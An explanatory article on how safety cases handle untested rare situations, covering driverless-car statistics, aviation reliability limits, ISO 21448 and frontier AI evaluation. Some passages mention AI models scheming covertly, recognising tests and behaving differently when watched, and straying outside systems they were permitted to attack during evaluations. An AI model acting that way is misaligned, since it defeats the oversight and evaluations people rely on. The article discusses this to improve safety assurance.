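# How safety cases argue about rare situations that no test sampled

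## What a safety case must say about situations nobody tested

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced) have also taken an interest in them.

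Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, which cover only a sample of the situations a system could meet. A driverless car can drive millions of miles without meeting a particular junction in a particular light with a lorry parked in the wrong place, but its developer still wants to claim that the car is safe there. So every safety case contains an argument about situations nobody tested, whether or not its writers state it.

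### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is data, such as test logs or analysis results. The argument gives the reasons for thinking the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars in a city where traffic must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. Its safety case claims that the cars do not endanger children getting on or off. The company divides this into two smaller claims: the car recognises an extended stop arm, and it then stays put until the bus driver folds the arm back. For evidence it has logs of 3,000 encounters, some on a test track and most in simulation, and the car stopped in all of them. (The company and its figures are invented.)

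Now a bus stops where five streets meet at odd angles, and a car approaches from a direction where the stop arm is nearly edge-on. None of the 3,000 encounters looked like this. The logs are still accurate, but they support a claim about this junction only if the company adds a premise. It might argue that the angle of approach doesn't affect detection, that such junctions are too rare to add much risk, or that a car that can't interpret the scene will stop and call a remote human. Each of these arguments could be wrong for a different reason.

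Safety-case writers sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety cases as a tree from a top-level goal down to the data, makes a missing argument easier to spot but does not supply it. Engineers call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety".

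A safety case can also use evidence other than test results. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft makers base their case on engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests such as bird strikes as one step among many, rather than on test planes not having crashed. This matters a great deal for untested situations, because a test result applies to a street only to the extent that the street resembles the test. If the company caps its cars at walking pace near any large stationary vehicle, the cap also works at junctions no engineer has visited, provided the car detects the vehicle.

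### Scenarios, domains and what remains

A scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time, including the road, the weather and what other people do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) distinguishes it from a scene, which is a snapshot. The bus standing at the junction is a scene. The bus braking, the arm swinging out, a child stepping down and a car arriving from the left make up a scenario.

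The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which the developer designed an automated vehicle to drive. The developer can shorten the argument by narrowing the ODD. If it excludes streets near schools at the end of the school day, it no longer has to show that its cars handle buses there, but it must show that the cars stay off those streets at that time.

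A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that causes hazardous behaviour in a system that has no fault. At the five-way junction, it would be the angle of the stop arm. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, and someone has to decide to accept it. As an example, Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that a training method cut the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. Whatever risk the method does not remove may become residual risk that the developer accepts. But figures like these are measured on a sample, so the true residual risk also includes whatever the sample missed.

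Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests represent. If the tests include 150 of 200 listed scenario types, coverage by type is 75%. If the 50 missing types together make up one encounter in a thousand, coverage weighted by frequency is 99.9%. Both figures depend on the list being complete, and neither measures risk. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery by inspecting a million Powerball tickets. At odds of one in 292 million, the sample would almost certainly contain no jackpot, though the jackpot is arguably the most important fact about the lottery. Severe crashes are similarly rare but important. Koopman expects driving to have a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many individually rare situations together account for much of the total risk.

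### Three practices that face the same problem

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault. The older ISO 26262 series deals with hardware failures and software faults, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption, so it covers sensors that perceive too little, algorithms whose decisions surprise other drivers, and specifications that omit an uncommon road sign. Developers who follow it set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the safety case must show the vehicle does not exceed, such as a limit on accidents per kilometre. They then choose a validation target, a measurable amount of evidence such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour. A separate clause covers unknown scenarios, including hazardous ones that the developers have not identified. The current edition dates from 2022, and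 ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists it as due for revision.

Developers of driverless cars use scenario-based validation to reduce an open-ended road network to a finite set of tests. They specify the space of relevant scenarios, use risk factors to pick out the critical ones, and derive concrete test cases from those. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets out this sequence for limited-access highways, so a school bus at a city junction falls outside it. Regulators have meanwhile moved towards the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles and built them around the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft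 contained no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers instead have to describe the conditions the system is designed to operate in (its operational design domain, or ODD), combine simulation with track and road tests, argue that the residual risk is not unreasonable, and monitor their cars in service. Without a numerical pass mark, much depends on how well a manufacturer argues about the situations it did not test.

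Frontier-model evaluation is the youngest of the three practices. Evaluators set a model tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and record whether it succeeds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed safety cases as assessments of a particular system, to complement developers' existing company-wide policies. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability evaluations were enough. That argument no longer works for at least one hazard. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each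 step. The argument that Astra's cybersecurity risk is acceptable therefore has to rest on safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that the company was still building towards.

The car developer can at least list streets, speeds and weather. The model developer has a harder time defining the full range of situations that the evaluations partly cover, because a general-purpose model accepts almost any request, often with tools attached.

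### Three gaps between testing and service

People use the phrase "the tests missed it" to describe very different problems, which a little notation can separate. For any scenario, let *p* be the share of trips in service that contain it, *q* the share of test trips that contain it, and *f* the chance that the car fails in that scenario. If we assume for simplicity that each trip contains one scenario, the failure rate in service is the sum of *p* × *f* over all scenarios, while the tests estimate the sum of *q* × *f*.

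A situation was never sampled when *q* is zero and *p* is not. The tests then contain no direct information about *f*, and no amount of recalculation will produce any. Some of these situations are exotic, but Koopman stresses that many are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole consist of the same parts. In the second case the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Combinations also multiply quickly: ten features of a junction with five possible values each give nearly ten million. (Koopman is writing about the data used to train a driving system, but the point carries over to the data used to test one.)

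Sampling at the wrong frequency is a milder problem, at least in principle. Suppose the car fails on one ordinary trip in a million and at one in ten awkwardly placed school buses. If one trip in 10,000 involves such a bus, the buses add ten failures per million trips, for a total of about eleven. If only one test trip in a million involves such a bus, the estimate from testing will be about 1.1 failures per million trips, a tenth of the true rate. An analyst can correct this by counting each test failure at a bus a hundred times. But the analyst must know *p* as well as the test frequency, and the tests must include enough buses to give a usable estimate of *f*.

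The remaining gap is a behaviour that nobody measured. Testers might drive the five-way junction a hundred times and log only collisions. If the car rolls past the stop arm every time but the road happens to be empty, the log shows a hundred clean runs. In this case *q* is ample and may even be exactly right, but *f* refers to the wrong event, so more runs would only increase false confidence. A model evaluation has the same gap if it scores whether a model completed a hacking exercise but ignores whether the model stayed inside the systems it had permission to attack.

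A difficulty peculiar to AI models is that they may recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking whether a model does this, according to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If evaluators scored the right behaviour but the model acted differently because it had noticed the test, they never sampled the situation in which it notices no test. This is a gap in sampling rather than measurement, so better scoring will not help. Evaluators need tests that the model cannot tell from real use, or evidence from real use.

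### Six argument patterns

An argument pattern is a reusable form of reasoning from evidence to a safety claim, whatever the system. The University of York publishes a set of them for autonomous systems. Six patterns bear on untested situations across the three practices:

- Enough failure-free exposure: the system has run for so long without a hazardous event that its true failure rate is very probably below the acceptance criterion.
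- A sufficiently complete catalogue: the developers have listed and tested the scenarios that matter, and whatever the list omits adds little risk.
- Extrapolation from near-failures: close calls happen often enough to count, and their frequency and severity allow an estimate of how often the worst outcome will occur.
- Inability: evaluations show that the model lacks the capability needed to cause the harm, so it cannot cause it in untested situations either.
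- Safe fallback: when the system cannot continue safely it stops or asks a human, and it does so in time.
- Finding and fixing hazards in service: monitoring reveals problems early, and the repairs work before much harm has accumulated.

Developers usually combine these, which can hide how much the safety case depends on one premise. Koopman describes current robotaxis as a hybrid in which a computer does most of the driving and remote assistants deal with what it cannot handle. The catalogue then need not be complete, provided the software detects when it cannot handle a situation, but Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in situations it was not trained for. He also cautions that retraining on a known problem does not always fix it, a difficulty Waymo's robotaxis have had with school buses. Even successful repairs may achieve little overall. *What's Hard About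 Long Tails?* argues that rare problems differ so much from one another that fixing one leaves the rest in place.

### When a pattern fails and when it survives

A pattern fails when an incident contradicts a premise it depends on, unless the claim still held, or the safety case had named that premise as weak beforehand and the planned response worked.

The wording matters because most top-level claims concern rates. One car passing one stopped bus does not refute the claim that the fleet has fewer than a given number of accidents per million miles, but it does refute the premise that the cars detect stop arms from every angle. If the catalogue argument needed that premise, the argument has failed, whatever the accident rate. The fallback argument would have held at the same junction if the company had written that detection from the side was uncertain, and if the car had stopped and called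 a remote assistant who kept it waiting. If the company issues a fix and the cars keep passing buses, the find-and-fix argument is in doubt.

The weak premise has to be on record before the incident, because almost any failure can be made to look foreseen afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this requirement. 卜 reports that a second team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and that the company keeps a plan for pausing all affected training if a new finding might invalidate the case. Outsiders can seldom check what was on record, because companies rarely publish complete safety cases. They often have to infer the premise from regulatory filings, investigations and public statements, and a verdict based on an inferred premise deserves less confidence.

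The absence of an incident is weak evidence that a pattern has survived. Suppose a fleet meets the awkward bus stop 20 times a year and drives past the stop arm every time, but a child is in the car's path on only one occasion in a hundred. The chance of a year without injury is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A fleet that always stopped would be certain to have a year without injury, so such a year hardly distinguishes the two fleets. AISI makes a related point about red teams, groups hired to break an AI system's safeguards. A red team's failure is evidence only if there is separate reason to think the team was capable and well motivated. For the bus stop, the separate reason would be a record of what the cars did on all 20 occasions, including when nobody was crossing.

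## What failure-free testing can and cannot prove

The invented company in the school-bus example had logged 3,000 encounters with no failures. If those encounters were a fair sample of the buses its cars will meet in service, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the cars fail at no more than about one bus in 1,000. It could not claim a rate of one in 10,000, however good the cars are, because cars that failed at one bus in 5,000 would pass the same test more often than not. The argument from failure-free exposure depends on this kind of calculation, which can also turn an acceptance criterion into a validation target.

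### The 3/n bound

Suppose a car has probability *r* of failing on any given mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *r*)^*n*, or about e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. A car with a high failure rate can still pass the test by luck, so the tester rules out only failure rates that would make this chance smaller than a chosen threshold, usually 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so after *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

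The 95% describes how reliably the test catches bad designs. A car design with a failure rate above 3/*n* had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The probability that a design with a clean run is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common good designs were to begin with. If only one design in a thousand were good enough, and the rest were just over the limit, about 98% of the designs that passed would be bad.

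In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the bound to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing ln 20 by 1.09 × 10^−8 gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. More common harms require far less driving. Reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, require 3.9 million miles without one, and reported crashes require 1.6 million.

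The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and so of passing the test. For an even chance of passing, the fleet would have to be about 4.3 times as safe as human drivers, and for a 90% chance, about 28 times. A single death raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

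Measuring the death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

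### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only to the software version that drove the miles, so a company that changes its software at mile 200 million has, strictly speaking, no miles on the new version. It may have good reasons to think the new version is at least as safe, but those reasons have to come from something other than the mileage.

The driving must also be representative, because the 3/*n* limit applies only to the mix of scenarios the cars met during the test. If a fleet drove 275 million failure-free miles on dry suburban roads, its failure rate in snow would still be unknown.

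It also matters whether trials are independent, because failures often cluster. If a snowstorm tends to catch the whole fleet at once, the number of storms is a better guide to sample size than the number of miles. Similarly, an AI developer who rewords 20 prompts into 1,000 may have closer to 20 trials. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite earlier calculations in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

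Kalra and Paddock also treated the human benchmark as fixed and known, a simplification they acknowledged. The American traffic death rate actually fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a changing benchmark makes the comparison even harder.

### The same problem in aircraft

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem a quarter-century earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, one copy of the equipment would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to demonstrate that.

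Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe about a program that has run for some time without failing. They used Bayesian inference, in which the observer starts with a prior (a probability distribution over possible failure rates) and updates it on the evidence. If the observer starts with no particular view, then after *t*₀ failure-free hours, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

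An observer with a more favourable prior can reach a strong conclusion sooner, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. In one example, a program must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it is tested for a thousand hours without failure. The observer reaches 50% only by starting at about 46%, so the test adds about four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini examined other possible sources of confidence and found each too weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded in eight projects out of eight, an assessor who started with no knowledge of the method can be only 90% confident that the ninth will succeed, far short of the certainty needed for a one-in-a-billion claim. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

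Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), which they followed with a journal article in 1993. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait would be over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

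They also examined a common way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as the original claim would. A driverless-car company also assumes independence if it multiplies the chance that the driving software misses a stopped bus by the chance that a backup system misses it, even though a bus that is hard for one to detect may well be hard for the other.

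Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they denied this and explained that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment was faithful and could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

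### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company knows something about a car before putting it on the road, so it seems wasteful to consider only mileage. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it needs a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior for which nobody has evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". It then finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with that statement could give.

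Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's example. They supposed that the company's goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Call the goal *g*, the human death rate *r*, and the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets the goal *θ*. The least favourable prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *g* and all the rest just above *r*, where a car that is too dangerous is hardest to expose. Reaching 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human then takes

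*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*r* − *g*)

miles without a death. With *θ* at 90% this comes to 69 million, a quarter of RAND's figure. With *θ* at 10% it is 476 million. At 50% the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's. At 95% it gives zero, because the assessor started with the confidence the test was meant to produce.

So the reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior. Before any road testing, somebody must justify 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and does not use machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. They would also want historical evidence of how often systems verified in that way turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This approach is sensible, but the subsystem has to recognise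 when to stop. If its sensors fail to detect an oddly placed school bus, the verification may not have covered that failure. The argument about untested situations is then part of the prior, where it is easier to overlook.

Under this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one. The method also requires much more driving once people have died. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation, because the deaths are strong evidence that the car never met its goal.

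Zhao and colleagues extended the calculation to a car whose software changes. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company releases version B. An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A can count all of A's miles towards B. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than A's original requirement because A started with strong evidence that it met its design goal, whereas B has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply if the company keeps the software and moves to a new city.

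*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) builds the method into a reusable argument, as a way to reduce the test mileage to a feasible level when prior confidence is already fairly high. Anyone who uses the method must first decide which claim they are making because, as Salako and Muhammad stress, a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. The worst case for "the death rate is below this limit" differs from the worst case for "the next million miles will be free of deaths", and an assessor who uses one in place of the other can end up too optimistic.

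### The 2025 argument about the RAND figure

In December 2025, Peter Bernard Ladkin (2025) started a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on the System Safety mailing list after the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the RAND paper in his newsletter. Koopman called the work dated. He wrote that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human benchmark. He added that a good average can hide concentrations of risk, or risk shifted from one group to another.

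Ladkin did not think the questions or the calculations were outdated, but he complained that RAND's researchers had not mentioned the two earlier results from aerospace. He was right about the calculations, since neither the formula nor its answer has changed. Koopman's objections make matters worse for a company that relies on mileage, because 275 million miles is too few if updates keep invalidating old miles.

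Derek Jones, arguing from the other side, suspected the researchers of choosing numbers to fit a conclusion, and asked in a later message why they had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. At that rate, they would cover RAND's 275 million miles in a little over five months.

The arithmetic is correct, but driving a fleet of 100,000 cars is no longer a test before release. If those cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, about 30 people would die over the 275 million miles. Strigini replied that RAND had asked how to justify allowing mass use in the first place, which is different from asking whether a vehicle already in mass use has proved safe. Aviation regulators can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have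 to judge whether it will be one of the rare exceptions.

Les Chambers took the strictest view of updates, arguing that a change to one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. That goes too far if there is independent evidence about the change. In the two-version calculation, 99% confidence that the new version is no worse preserves most of the value of the old miles, while 80% confidence preserves very little. But few companies have published grounds for 99% confidence in a retrained network. Strigini defended RAND's conclusion only for the case where mileage is the sole evidence, and added that confidence after a failure-free record depends heavily on the confidence that came before it.

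### Why fixing what turns up may not be enough

The discussion so far has assumed that the car doesn't change during testing. In practice, developers fix the problems they find, which can lower the failure rate as the miles add up. However, Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that repeated driving, failing and fixing may never make the car acceptably safe if the surprises come from a heavy tail.

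Suppose there are two hypothetical worlds. World A has ten triggering conditions, and a car meets each one once in 10 million miles on average. World B has 100,000, and a car meets each one once in 100 billion miles on average. In both worlds, every encounter is hazardous until the developer fixes the trigger, and every fix works. Both start with one hazard per million miles, so a tester cannot tell them apart from the hazard rate alone.

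After 10 million miles, a given trigger in world A has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of never having appeared. The developer has found and fixed about six of the ten, and the hazard rate has fallen to 37% of its original value. In world B, the developer has fixed about ten triggers, but 99,990 are left and the hazard rate has fallen by one part in 10,000.

| Miles driven, fixing each trigger when first seen | Hazards per million miles, world A | Hazards per million miles, world B |
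|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| 100 million | 0.00005 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 billion | practically 0 | 0.37 |

Real software seems to lie somewhere between the two. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data showing that, in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

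Butler and Finelli extended the reliability trend from one experimental program to estimate when it would be reliable enough for an aircraft. Testers would have to remove about 17 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 22 billion test cases. Running those cases would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in service and ran a thousand times faster in testing.

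All of this assumes that fixes work. A bad fix can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large, repeatedly repaired systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) points out that a system engineers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find, so passing the old tests again is weak reassurance.

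### Estimating the risk from triggers nobody has seen

A developer wants to know which world the cars are in, and the record of what has already turned up offers a clue. The method for using it goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The obvious way to estimate how common something is, using its share of the observations so far, gives everything unseen a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the probability this leaves out as missing probability mass. Good and Turing estimated it from the things that had appeared exactly once.

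The number of triggers seen exactly once on the road, divided by the miles driven, estimates the combined rate of all the triggers not yet seen. If a car meets a trigger at rate *λ* per mile and the fleet drives *T* miles, the chance that the trigger has not appeared is e^(−*λT*), so on average it contributes *λ*e^(−*λT*) to the unseen rate. The chance that it has appeared exactly once is *λT*e^(−*λT*), which gives the same *λ*e^(−*λT*) when divided by *T*. This holds for every trigger, common or rare, so it holds for the total, and the estimate doesn't require knowing how many triggers exist.

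In world A, 10 million miles produce on average 3.7 triggers seen exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.37 unseen hazards per million miles. This matches the true figure. In world B, almost every trigger that appears does so only once. There are about ten of these, so the estimate is one unseen hazard per million miles, which is also correct to within a hundredth of a percent.

Any single log will differ from these averages, but repeated triggers are a good way to tell the two worlds apart. The chance that at least one trigger has turned up twice in 10 million miles is about 95% in world A and about one in 2,000 in world B. A developer has reason to hope that fixing problems will help if the same few keep recurring, but not if every problem is new.

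After the developer fixes the software to handle a trigger, encountering that trigger again no longer produces a hazard, but the developer must still log each encounter. Otherwise every trigger would appear exactly once in the count, and the estimate for world A would be 0.63 instead of 0.37.

The sample is also small. Ten million miles in either world yield only about ten encounters with a trigger, and the method's accuracy depends on the number of encounters. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out a more usual form of the estimate, which uses the share of observations that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of this form at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. The typical error is therefore up to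 roughly 25 percentage points for ten observations and 2.5 for 1,000.

Like the 3/*n* bound, the method assumes independent observations from the same conditions the cars will meet later, so a log from Phoenix gives no estimate of the unseen triggers in Boston. The method also requires somebody to decide when two events have the same trigger, and that decision can determine the estimate. If engineers describe each event in enough detail, every trigger is unique and the whole hazard rate counts as unseen, but if they file every event under "perception error", no trigger after the first is new. A trigger counts only if somebody notices it, so a log of collisions alone is not enough.

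*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to deployed machine-learning systems. It adds a threshold, so the estimate can include conditions that appear too rarely in the data to support a reliability claim, as well as those that never appear. This is often more useful for a safety case, because passing a school bus successfully once is hardly better evidence than never having passed one.

None of these estimates measures severity. The formula uses only counts, so an unseen trigger that would scrape a bumper counts the same as one that would kill someone. If a fleet meets one unseen hazard per million miles and one in 1,000 of those hazards kills somebody, they cause deaths at about a tenth of the American rate for 2013, but if one in ten does, they cause deaths at about nine times the American rate. The log of triggers seen exactly once could be the same in both cases.

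## How ISO 21448 argues about unknown hazardous scenarios

Developers can use statistics to estimate roughly how often a car will meet hazards that nobody has seen. ISO 21448 adds a process for looking for hazards, deciding how much risk to accept and when to release the car, and choosing what to monitor afterwards.

### Dangerous without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the car's specified behavior is safe, so it misses hazards that come from the specification itself. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives potholes as an example. If nobody wrote a requirement for the car to slow down on bad surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has behaved as specified. An ISO 26262 analysis would find no malfunction and so would produce no safety measure.

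Perception causes a different problem. A specification might require the car to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system does this every time, so enough testing will always turn up a violation. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, but they cannot eliminate all of these perception errors.

ISO 21448 calls both problems functional insufficiencies. The pothole case is a gap in the specification, and the pedestrian case is a limit of the technology. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it, and even then it may not lead to harm. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, traces one such chain for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the standard's subject.) A car follows a truck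 that has plates of ice on its roof. The car does not recognise the ice as a load that could fall, so it keeps its usual distance, which is too short. Nobody is hurt unless the ice slides off. If it does and the car swerves, the car could hit a vehicle in the next lane, roll over or meet oncoming traffic.

### The four areas

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. The invented school-bus company from earlier could fill in the four areas like this:

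| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a bus with its stop arm in plain view | Area 2: a bus with its stop arm edge-on, after a test in which the car drove past |
| Unknown | Area 4: a bus in an unusual colour, which the car would handle well | Area 3: the edge-on stop arm, before anyone has noticed the problem |

The developer tries to shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Searching and testing move a scenario from area 3 to area 2, where it is known but still hazardous. A redesign or a restriction on where the car drives then moves it to area 1, where it is known and not hazardous. Finding a scenario doesn't make anyone safer by itself, because the car behaves the same way until the developer makes one of these changes.

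Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system as well as the scenario. A software update could therefore make a harmless scenario hazardous without anyone noticing. They add that whether a scenario is "known" depends on the organization, since a manufacturer and a testing body may each have their own database.

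### From hazards to release

ISO 21448 sets out the process in normative clauses 5 to 13, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises. The process begins in clause 5 with a description of what the system should do and how its designers have allowed for its limits.

In clause 6, the developer identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria. According to Putze, the standard treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions at this point and leaves out exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. The criteria can be quantitative or qualitative. For instance, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers already know how to handle.

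Numerical criteria can come from several principles, which can give different limits. "Positive risk balance" requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers do. "Minimum endogenous mortality" limits the risk of death a technology may add to a small fraction of the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Werling and colleagues use a twentieth of a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year, which is 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours for someone who spends 400 hours a year in the car.

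Under clause 7, the developer searches for triggering conditions by examining the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and the ways people might misuse the system. Misuse can itself be a trigger, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city and it fails to react to a stop sign. It can also make a hazard harder to control, as when the driver of a car that needs supervision falls asleep. If the car's response to a trigger is unacceptable, the remedies in clause 8 include changing the system, restricting its use and handing control to somebody else.

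The developer then plans the tests and sets validation targets (clause 9). Clause 10 deals with known scenarios. Engineers test the sensing, planning and actuation, then the integrated vehicle, and evaluate the risk that the known hazardous scenarios still pose.

Clause 11 deals with area 3. The developer cannot list unknown scenarios, so it has to make a claim about their combined effect. The standard's test, as Birkemeyer and colleagues quote it, is whether the "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour" is sufficiently small. The clause calls for two documents, the validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk.

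The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. Its introduction gives examples of validation work, such as long-term driving, test-track driving, simulation and the deliberate injection of potential triggering conditions. An annex in ISO's 2021 draft also covers how to sample scenarios and reduce the amount of validation testing. But the developer chooses the methods, and the acceptance criterion from clause 6 determines what counts as "sufficiently small".

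Clause 12 combines the evidence and ends with a recommendation on release. The 2021 draft devotes about 19 pages to examples of the whole argument in Goal Structuring Notation, so a developer who follows the standard closely has most of a safety case. Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, covers monitoring after release and a process for resolving any issues found.

The finished argument combines four patterns. The search for triggers and the tests of known scenarios make up a catalogue, and clause 11 usually adds some form of failure-free exposure. Handing over control is a fallback, and clause 13 covers finding and fixing hazards in service. But a company that is unsure of its catalogue may assume that the endurance run would have exposed any serious omission, even if the run was far too short to do so.

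### From acceptance criterion to validation target

An annex to the standard works through the case of automatic emergency braking that activates for no reason, so that the car behind may run into it. Putze gives the formula:

*A*(H) = *R*(HB) × *P*(E | HB) × *P*(C | E) × *P*(S | C)

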